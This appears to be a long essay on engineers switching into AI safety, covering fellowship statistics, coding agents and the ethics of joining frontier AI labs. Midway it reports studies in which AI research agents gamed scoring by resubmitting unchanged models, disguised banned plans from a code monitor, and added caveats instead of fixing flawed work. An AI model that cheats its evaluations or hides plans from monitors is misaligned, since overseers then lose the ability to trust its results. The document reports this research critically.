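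The applicant who logged 31 hours had a similar experience. Mentors asked about a research benchmark and about evaluation work at METR, but little about software engineering. In the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, the host says that applicants in practice need some tangible research output to get in. An engineer with ten years of excellent commercial work may have none. References can also be a problem. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation did better, while those with references from other industries tended to do worse. The references themselves may not have caused the difference, since people who can get one from a safety organisation have usually done some safety work already.

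According to MATS (2026), mentors working on control and oversight (watching and restraining models that might misbehave) gave more weight to software engineering than other mentors did.

A rejection is also weak evidence about ability. MATS found that a timed coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows' work. This may be partly because most fellows had done well on the test, so their scores varied little. Everything in the application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

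### Taking a course

ARENA teaches the machine learning that safety research uses, and in some ways suits engineers better. It assesses programming skill with a coding test and interviews, and also considers how likely applicants are to work on safety rather than on AI in general. For its course in January and February 2026, ARENA received about 370 applications and selected 34 people, or about 9%. Nine of them couldn't come and four people from earlier rounds joined, so 29 took part. ARENA provided accommodation near the course. The teaching lasted four weeks, and participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them more than nine.

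Seven of the 29 participants had at least a year's experience as software engineers. ARENA counted six such engineers in the previous cohort and five in the one before, which makes 18 of the 84 participants across the three cohorts, or about one in five. An earlier cohort may have had more, since ARENA counted ten of its 33 participants as having over four years' experience at top companies.

On the last day of ARENA's 2026 course, four of the 29 participants were being considered for safety jobs, 24 were applying or planning to apply, and one was working on alignment part-time and didn't want to go full-time. ARENA has good evidence that people enjoyed the course and felt more skilled after it, but a survey on the last day was too early to show whether they found work.

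BlueDot followed its participants for longer. It admitted 342 people to a course in 2022, of whom 18 were already working on AI safety. Two years later 123 were, or 36%. But 85 of the 105 newcomers had said when they applied that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot believed that most of the other 20 would not have entered it without the course. By that estimate, the course changed the career direction of fewer than 20 people, at most 6% of those who took it. BlueDot also thought it had helped many of the 85 find useful work sooner, which is harder to check.

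### Studying alone and working in public

Anyone can start studying AI safety without permission, and the main cost is lost pay. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* treats the decision as a gamble and gives the hypothetical example of Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-30s with six months' savings. She loses money and momentum each month she is out of work. The loss to the field is easy to overlook because it is spread across many people. If one in four people like Alice gets a safety job after six months, experienced engineers spend a combined 24 months out of work for each one who gets in. Only some of what they learn will be useful elsewhere.

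Grants can cover part of this cost. 80,000 Hours suggested two funds to engineers in 2022, and *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends Coefficient Giving's career transition grants, particularly for people in mid-career. But the money can run out before the recipient finds a job. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is a first-person account by someone who had funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and who had decided that $5,000 a month was enough to live on. Two funds then rejected the writer's applications for more. The writer knew of no organisation in the field that would hire a remote worker, and took a software engineering job outside it.

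Public work, such as contributing to open-source tools, gives employers something to inspect. One of the professionals interviewed in 2026 built evaluation tools in the evenings without pay. Another, with ten years' experience in product work, was told to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what sort of project would count. There are no figures on how many contributors get jobs this way. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, whose author spent about seven months focused on applications in 2025, recommends independent work to people who keep being turned down. It limits this advice to those who can motivate themselves and have enough money to fall back on, which excludes many parents and people with mortgages.

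### Why 80% isn't an applicant's chance

MATS says that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. This figure leaves out applicants who didn't get in, and about 94% of those who applied for summer 2026 received no offer.

The figure also doesn't measure what MATS added. MATS picks the strongest few of its applicants, many of whom already have research to show, so they had a good chance of getting a safety job anyway. If, say, 60% of them would have found one without the programme, MATS raised the rate by 20 points, to 80%. Nobody has measured how many would have. Less selective programmes report much lower rates, such as BlueDot's 36%. An independent evaluation of AI Safety Camp, a short programme in which newcomers work on a project in teams, estimated that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become safety researchers. The definitions differ, but selection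 probably explains a good part of the gap.

Survivorship bias can raise such figures further, because people who left the field are less likely to answer a survey about it. In MATS's 2024 survey, 72 alumni replied, 46% of those asked, and 78% of the respondents were doing alignment work. The true share among everyone asked was presumably between about 36%, if none of the nonrespondents were doing such work, and about 90%, if all of them were. The 78% also included 29 percentage points for independent researchers, so only about half of the respondents were working on alignment for an employer. In 2025, 123 alumni volunteered for another survey. MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that they were mostly engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper limit.

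The 80% comes from MATS and the 3% acceptance rate from other fellowships, and no programme is known to have both, so it would also be wrong to correct the 80% by multiplying the two. The result, 2.4%, would make the attempt look nearly hopeless.

About 26% of the applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants may have improved, or the weaker ones may not have tried again. A typical applicant to five programmes, each with a 3% acceptance rate, has a more than 3% chance of getting into at least one. The chance would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, if the decisions were independent, but it is lower because the programmes look for similar things.

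The multiplication also assumes that everyone whom a fellowship rejects fails to enter the field. The full calculation for one programme is:

chance of a safety job = (chance of admission × chance of a job if admitted) + (chance of rejection × chance of a job if rejected)

Suppose that people the fellowship rejects still have a 10% chance (an invented figure) of getting a safety job by another route. An applicant's total chance is then (0.03 × 0.80) + (0.97 × 0.10), or about 12%, five times the first answer. Four fifths of those who got safety jobs would be people the fellowship had rejected. This result depends mainly on the 10% figure, for which nobody has data.

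The 80% rate is also not a safe forecast for the much larger number of people now finishing fellowships. If 80% of 2,000 fellows started work in AI safety in one year, the field would need 1,600 places for them. The 80,000 Hours job board listed about 1,200 safety and security jobs a year between 2023 and 2026, many of them for people with more experience. The comparison is rough, because some employers hire without advertising, some fellows go back to university, and some people finish two fellowships. Even so, the rate will probably fall unless hiring grows quickly or many more fellows work independently.

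### Engineers who tried

*My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes a senior software developer who in 2022 allowed about six months to become a research engineer at an AI lab, but it took much longer. The developer completed a machine learning safety bootcamp with a stipend, but emigrated that summer after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, read research papers in English slowly, and spent too much of the first year on theory. In 2023 the developer put 453 hours into one AI Safety Camp project, which led to a workshop paper, and later thought the team should have published its existing results months earlier.

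The developer then took part in ARENA and MATS, but got more from a bounty scheme run by the UK government's AI institute. They wrote two proposals in a few hours each, the institute accepted both, and about three weeks' work on one of the evaluations earned a bounty. The account ends with advice to choose projects of one or two months and spend much less time on theory. By then the developer was working independently and did not have the lab job that was the aim in 2022. Someone in this position could still count as a success in MATS's figures, since the 2024 survey counted independent researchers.

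*An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026) describes an attempt that ended without a job. Its author had been a developer in Montreal for about five years and was burnt out by early 2023. The author thought machine learning researchers and policymakers misunderstood each other, and took a master's degree in Canada to work between them, won scholarships, did a government internship and sent research summaries to a senior official. After graduating, the author applied for every government post that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation that was hiring and had links to a major international report on AI safety, but got no interviews.

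The author attributes the outcome to a shortage of jobs in Canada, employers' preference for people who had already worked in government or AI governance, and the difficulty of convincing employers that the misunderstanding the author hoped to fix was real. People in the field had kept saying that the author sounded very well qualified, but this was a poor guide to what employers would do. Because the author was seeking policy work, the case is weak evidence of how the same person would have done in applications for engineering jobs.

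Marais (2026) was still trying to move into AI safety when she wrote *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* in June. She is a freelance web designer and developer who became alarmed about AI in late 2025, partly because of its effect on her own trade. She was looking for work as a generalist, so a specialist in distributed systems won't learn much from her experience.

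Cases like these can show that an outcome is possible, such as an experienced developer completing several respected programmes and still not having the job they wanted. They can also suggest causes worth checking, such as studying too much theory or trusting other people's encouragement. They can't show how common any outcome is. Engineers who got a job on their first application have little reason to write a post-mortem, and those who returned to their old work after a few unanswered applications probably won't write one either. The people who do write tend to have tried for a long time, and many still belong to the community that reads their posts.

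### What would settle it

To find out how engineers fare, a study would have to record every applicant's previous occupation and follow all of them, including those who are rejected. MATS already has most of what it needs to begin. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* breaks applicants down by level of education and by whether they are still studying. Previous occupation would be a small addition, and MATS could then contact all 2,203 people after one, two and three years.

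MATS could also estimate how much the fellowship helped. In 2026, 126 people received offers, and another 63 whom mentors had ranked went on a waiting list. The people near the bottom of the first group and the top of the second should be fairly similar, so a large difference in their later careers would suggest that the fellowship had an effect. One year of data wouldn't be enough for engineers alone. If a quarter of the offers went to engineers, that would be about 32 people, and a success rate of 80% among them would have a margin of error of about 14 points. MATS would need to combine several years or share data with other programmes. Employers would also have to take part, because engineers who apply directly for jobs or transfer within their companies don't appear in a fellowship's records.

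## Does AI-written code weaken the case for engineers?

In his 2021 argument, Andy Jones assumed that a lot of software takes a lot of engineers. Coding agents put that assumption in doubt. If an agent can build an experiment on a large model in an afternoon, the skill that was scarce in 2021 no longer is. A safety team with one salary to spend might then do better to hire another researcher or buy more computing time.

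This argument works only if agents can write the code and writing it was what limited the team. The evidence that agents can write it is now strong, at least inside AI companies.

### How much of the code agents write

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent. The 80% figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. The higher estimate is probably closer to the share in safety research, where much of the code never goes into a product.

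In October, Anthropic reported in the prospectus for its planned share sale that Claude made over 90% of the company's code "contributions" in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution and that the figure comes from internal records no outsider has verified. Because Anthropic sells Claude, the figure is also an advertisement.

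These percentages don't show how much work is left for people. If an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a day while her agents add another 900, the agents' share is 90%, but she writes as much as before. Anthropic's engineers do seem to have moved from writing code to directing and reviewing it, but measures of their output are hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The prospectus gives a figure of more than 45 times for the following quarter. Either the amount of code rose sharply in one quarter or the two documents count it differently. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that AI let them produce four times as much, but the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

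At other companies, AI initially wrote a smaller share of the code. Microsoft's chief executive put the share there at about 30% in April 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But by April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of code changes at one mid-sized software company that had pushed its engineers to use it.

### Agents that do safety research

Agents can now do much more of an experiment than write the code. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic.

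For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts such as using the test data. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

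On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If the model got 60% before training and 80% after, the method had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method couldn't succeed by improving results on one benchmark and none of the others.

For all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

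For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the experimenters then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Five agents cost at most $960 for the full 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each for use of the model and not counting chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

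Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison. The agents could see how an idea scored and then improve it, while the researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Frontier companies may have stronger researchers than the 28, with more time and resources. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

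This experiment is at least as worrying for some researchers as for engineers. The agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea, so they were doing part of the thinking as well as the programming. The people most at risk may be the fast experimenters whom safety teams wanted most in 2024.

The agents didn't supply the test environment, which hid the benchmark from them, stopped them from altering the scores and checked their code before every run. A later review still found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, but in others it had tried to disguise a banned plan. Building an environment that can withstand such cheating is engineering work, and the results would mean little without it.

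An earlier demonstration at Anthropic had the same strengths and limits. Two researchers spent about a week on a problem in supervising strong models with weaker ones and closed 23% of a performance gap. AI agents closed 97% of it, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Many problems in AI safety have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of the research are too vague to grade reliably. Automated work on them could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had made a system safe.

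Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this more open kind of problem. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one of them from the UK AI Security Institute on the personas that language models adopt. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs to write a paper fit for a leading conference. People who had written the original paper then graded the agent's work.

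The agents were able to do the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

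Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. A repeat of one project with another company's model failed in similar ways, but newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. The contrast with Chen's experiment is still informative because both studies mainly used the same model. That model beat experienced researchers when someone had built a good way to score its work, and did poor research when nobody had.

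### What happens when coding gets faster

In an invented example, an experiment takes ten working days: five to write the code, three to check the code and results, and two to decide what to test and what the results mean. If agents make the coding five times faster, it takes one day and the whole experiment takes six, which is about 1.67 times faster overall.

Under Amdahl's law, if coding takes a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). In the example, even instant coding would only double the overall speed. Judgement and checking, which used to take half the time, now take five days out of six. Making the coding five times faster again would save less than a day, while halving the time spent on checking would save a day and a half.

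Agents still seem to need human attention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure doesn't show whether someone had spotted a subtle error or had just told the agent to try again.

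But agents have also taken over some useful engineering work at OpenAI. The company reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance has fallen as researchers take these problems to agents, and one team has stopped holding the sessions.

The best evidence about checking comes from outside AI safety. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Some of this increase had other causes, and a cautious comparison of each developer with colleagues in the same month gives a gain of about 1.5 times.

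The company produced about three times as many changes as in early 2025, partly because more developers were contributing. Only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap.

The number of code changes with no human review grew faster than their percentage, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. In early 2026, there were about 310 changes for every 100 the year before, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many.

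He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly got worse. For example, developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes. But this measure can miss slow damage and faults that nobody has noticed yet. Customers will often complain eventually about a fault in a company's software, but probably nobody will complain about a fault in an evaluation that makes a model look safer than it is.

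*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a larger study using records from 718 firms, found a similar bottleneck. Agents made developers more productive at coding, but firms' software output didn't rise to match. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

### Junior and senior engineers

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed hiring managers and research leads, who expected agents to help senior engineers most. They said experienced engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell it what to fix. Junior engineers often accept badly designed code as long as it works, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years, and to value judgement and the ability to direct AI systems more.

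The study by He seems to contradict the managers' claim about seniors, but it counted changes, and the managers were talking about quality. Adopting AI raised output by 27% among developers below senior level, 42% among senior engineers and 39% among the staff engineers above them, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. By this measure, a junior's tangled code counts as a gain until somebody has to rewrite it.

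The age of the code made a clearer difference. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022. In older ones the rise was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers who can find their way around a large, old codebase may therefore keep their advantage longer.

Anthropic's hiring has shifted away from juniors, as the managers expected. Since the start of 2025, the junior share of its new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, according to a company report covered in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Inc. Russia adds that juniors fell from 21% to 14% of all technical staff.

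These are shares of a workforce that has grown from 940 to 5,300. If the percentages apply at about the same dates, the number of junior technical staff rose from roughly 120 to roughly 400. So Anthropic still employs juniors, though a beginner's chances against experienced applicants have probably worsened. The figures cover the whole company, and its safety teams may differ. Safety organisations were already advertising few entry-level posts in June 2026.

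If employers hire few juniors, they will eventually run short of seniors. Agents could make this worse by hindering learning. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who didn't use AI. They were also not significantly faster on average. A junior who delegates everything may never learn to see what is wrong with an agent's work.

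Agents also help some newcomers. The Cognitive Revolution mentions that agents are starting to lower the engineering barrier to success in AI research. Someone with good research ideas and average programming skills can now run experiments that used to require an engineer's help. That is good for the field, but it doesn't help a junior engineer whose main advantage was programming.

### Who checks the code

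One could conclude from this that AI safety needs fewer engineers, that it needs only senior ones, or that it will still need engineers, but mainly to check safety code that agents have written.

The ten-day experiment shows why people can disagree about the same evidence. Before agents, an engineer spent five days writing code and a researcher spent five on everything else, so a team needed one engineer for each researcher. Now the coding takes one day. If researchers continue to do the checking, one engineer can support five researchers. If the engineer takes over the three days of checking, she spends four days on each experiment and the researcher spends two, so each researcher needs two engineers. The demand for engineers therefore depends on whether researchers, engineers or nobody does the checking.

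At some companies, people are checking code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An employer that saves hours on coding doesn't have to spend them on checking, and may prefer to run more experiments.

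Agents may also take over some of the checking. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website for using Claude if it had read every change. Agents may also become capable of research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher's decision had led a project astray and asked models what to do next. A judge, also a Claude model, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's decision 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

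Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to continue a piece of research only if the people responsible for it understand it. Independent auditors would choose the research and question those people, who would have to explain, without help from AI, its design and how its code behaves. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. No company is known to have adopted such a rule, though Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that it doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding (Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026)).

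AI-written code probably does reduce the need for engineers whose main skill is turning a clear specification into working code. AI safety still needs engineers who can find the fault in code that appears to work, and they need not be senior, since years of experience are only a rough guide to that ability. This kind of checking is the most convincing case for engineers in AI safety, because so many serious faults there produce no error message. For example, if an agent writes a harness that counts crashed runs as failures, nothing will look wrong until somebody asks why the runs crashed.

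An engineer can practise this before anyone hires her, for instance on the public tests in Inspect Evals. She would have to work out what a test's code really measures and show that the score is wrong.

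## Can engineers add to the risk by working at AI companies?

An engineer who can find faults in an AI company's code can also help the company build a stronger model. Some people who worry about AI think engineers shouldn't work at these companies, even on safety teams. They fear that engineers' work will make models more capable, that their presence will lead people to trust the companies more than they should, and that they will have too little power to change what the companies do.

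### Safety work that makes models stronger

In the post *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, the author always answers "No" when asked whether engineers should work at a leading AI company. The author thinks most safety work at these companies helps them keep building bigger models, or gives them an excuse to, without solving the hard problems.

One of the post's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind OpenAI's backflipping robot. Developers later used it to train chatbots, which helped make them marketable products. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) agrees that the method has arguably sped up the whole field, although it has also helped developers control their models.

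Work on shared infrastructure has the same problem. Suppose a company uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and 95% for making models more capable (the figures are invented), and an engineer makes the shared training software 10% more efficient. Safety researchers gain the equivalent of 0.5% of the company's computing power, and the teams making models more capable gain 9.5%. Her work reduces the risk only if a unit of computing power does more than 19 times as much good in safety research as it does harm in making models more capable.

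If the safety share were 20%, the factor would be only 4. OpenAI promised that share to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained when he resigned in 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

People who defend these jobs reply that safety research needs the strongest models, which the companies control. 80,000 Hours points out that staff also get more computing power, better infrastructure and stronger collaborators than they would outside. The post's author accepts that companies have produced landmark safety research, including much of the world's work on interpretability, but expects a company to use any finding that can make its models more capable. The author also warns that contracts may prevent staff from sharing an important safety discovery.

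How much access matters depends on the project. Studying a fault in an unreleased model requires the company's permission, but METR's staff got that permission from OpenAI without becoming employees. Researchers can study other faults in small models, as in Chen's experiment. So access is a good reason to take only some safety jobs.

### Four jobs compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements about how far a company could turn each engineer's work to building stronger models.

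| Job | How the work could add to capability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Training infrastructure | The company trains its next model with the same software | High |
| Evaluation | Developers adjust a model until it scores better on the test | Moderate |
| Monitoring of deployed models | Reports of misuse help to improve the next model, and monitoring makes it easier to release a powerful one | Low to moderate |
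| Security | There is little direct use, though secrecy protects the company's lead | Low |

Even engineers who evaluate models can add to the risk. If they write a test of whether a model can find security flaws, a team that wants to sell a model with that ability can use the test to measure its progress. Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping the test tasks from the people who train the models, if their managers allow it.

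Security is the easiest of the four to defend. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial no matter how responsible the company is, because a thief who copies a model won't keep its safeguards. The post's author makes no exception for security, and tells engineers to avoid any organisation explicitly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.

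Engineers are more exposed to this problem than policy staff because software works for anyone who runs it, while a memo about when to delay a release can't speed up a training run. Policy staff have a different problem, which is that they help shape the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

It is less clear that engineers are more likely than researchers to add to the risk. A research idea can spread through the whole industry, as learning from human feedback did, while a company's infrastructure code usually stays inside the company. But researchers have more say over what they work on, and managers can easily move a good engineer to another team. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other ones. An engineer probably adds more to AI capabilities in an ordinary week than a safety researcher does, but the largest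 single contributions have probably come from research.

### A reputation the company hasn't earned

In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless, and of failing to prioritise meaningful safety work. In the discussion that followed, Raemon also objected to "safetywashing", in which a company's safety work makes it look more careful than it is. Recruits, journalists and officials can't see how managers make decisions, so they judge a company partly by the people who work there. A respected engineer on the safety team improves the company's reputation even if managers ignore her advice.

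The usual reply is that the company will have a safety team anyway, and if she refuses the job, someone less careful will take it. This is weaker for safety jobs, which attract hundreds of applicants, many of whom care about the risks. If the next candidate is as careful as she is, the reply gives her no reason to accept, and by the earlier calculation of what one more engineer adds, she may contribute little that the next candidate wouldn't. The reply is more plausible for jobs outside the safety team, where the next candidate may never have thought about the risks, but those are also the jobs in which she would do most to make models more capable.

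80,000 Hours rejects a similar argument, that harmful work makes no difference if someone else would do it anyway. A company that offers an engineer a job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, so any harmful work would go faster with her there. The post's author notes that "better me than the alternative" assumes she is no better than others at advancing AI but does make a difference to safety. Both assumptions can be true, since two engineers who write equally good code may differ in whether they report a fault. But an engineer who relies on this argument should be able to name a decision she would make differently from the person likely to be hired instead.

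Without a limit like this, the argument would justify almost any job. A programmer could justify working for money launderers by saying that someone else in the job would help them launder more.

Whole companies can reason this way too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people there understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly (Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026)). If every company believes this about the others, each has a reason to go faster.

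### Little power, and the chance to speak up

The post's author thinks nobody who joins a leading company now could slow AI development from the inside. A new employee would have to gain influence without losing her own views, push the company to act against its financial interests and survive the backlash. 80,000 Hours is less pessimistic, but it also says the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. It adds that colleagues take criticism more seriously from people who are very good at their main work.

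Even an employee with no say over policy can report problems. The author has three doubts about this. Companies may reserve the most important information for senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and outsiders may not recognise the evidence as alarming. The first doubt seems less convincing for engineers, because whoever is on call sees the alerts. But the attack on Hugging Face showed that seeing an alert isn't enough.

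A recent dispute at OpenAI shows what speaking to outsiders can involve. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of that attack. On 11 September 2026, he wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. About three weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). They were Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

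Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its investigation found the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information (Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

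Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three did. But even if they did break a rule, colleagues who don't know exactly what is forbidden may well say less to people outside. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours considers the evidence against the researchers "somewhere between weak and nonexistent", according to a summary of his commentary in 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*. He also says that Google DeepMind has had staff sign contracts that bar them for life from criticising anything Google does. An engineer who is relying on being able to speak up should find out what her contract forbids before she signs it.

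### What the advisers say

80,000 Hours' recommendation on working at a frontier AI company is "it's complicated". It thinks most jobs there speed up progress towards dangerous systems, and advises people to avoid them unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want the company to succeed. It makes an exception for jobs that directly address the risks, such as safety research and engineering, security and some governance work. It also advises people who join to keep friends outside the company and save enough to be able to quit, because high pay and rewards for staying can make it hard to leave.

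80,000 Hours considers scaling up models the most dangerous kind of capability work, and fine-tuning and building applications less dangerous. This advice dates from August 2024, and companies have since made large gains from further training after the initial stage, so the distinction is probably weaker now. 80,000 Hours also considers the argument that delaying AI progress could be harmful. If progress pauses while the supply of computing power keeps growing, later progress could come in a rush, leaving less time to study models that resemble dangerous ones but are still harmless.

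Wiblin's advice became stricter in late 2026, when he urged everyone working at an AI company to reconsider whether their current job is their best opportunity. He thinks helping to make models more capable looks worse than before, especially if it leads to AI systems improving themselves sooner.

Holden Karnofsky took a similar view in 2023, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He recommended safety research, engineering and security, and thought security was getting too little attention. He called other jobs at AI companies a debatable path, and thought it reasonable to believe that they did more harm than good. He disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic, where he now works too. He argues that if Anthropic slowed down alone, competitors who don't believe in the risks would welcome it. Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky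 cofounded, is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

The person who ran the 80,000 Hours job board replied to Raemon in 2024 that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer. The board had already cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work. It would keep listing security jobs even if its staff were sure a company was reckless, because a stolen model would make things worse. A team that published no relevant safety research for about a year might lose its listings. Critics replied that many readers would take a listing as an endorsement anyway, and that a company can call almost any job "alignment".

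This matters more now to experienced engineers who use the 80,000 Hours job board. The board no longer lists mid-career or senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change, according to *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026).

### People who left and people who stayed

Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and disclosed that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. He thought he might do the most good at Anthropic, although he took the risk of catastrophe seriously and supported restraint in building stronger models.

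Three months later Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that she objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, a very different concern from extinction.

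Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention, partly because important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed with his warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low, but said that Anthropic, though trying its best, had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't on track to find one.

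Hubinger and Coxon seem to disagree less about the danger than about how to respond to it. Their jobs also differed. Coxon trained new models on huge amounts of data, work that 80,000 Hours already advised most people to avoid, so his departure is weak evidence about whether an engineer should join a safety team. Leaving one company also doesn't always mean rejecting the others. By one former employee's estimate, only about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 staff working on the safety of very advanced AI were still there by mid-2024, but two of the best known joined Anthropic to do safety research (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*).

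### Have safety staff changed a company's decision?

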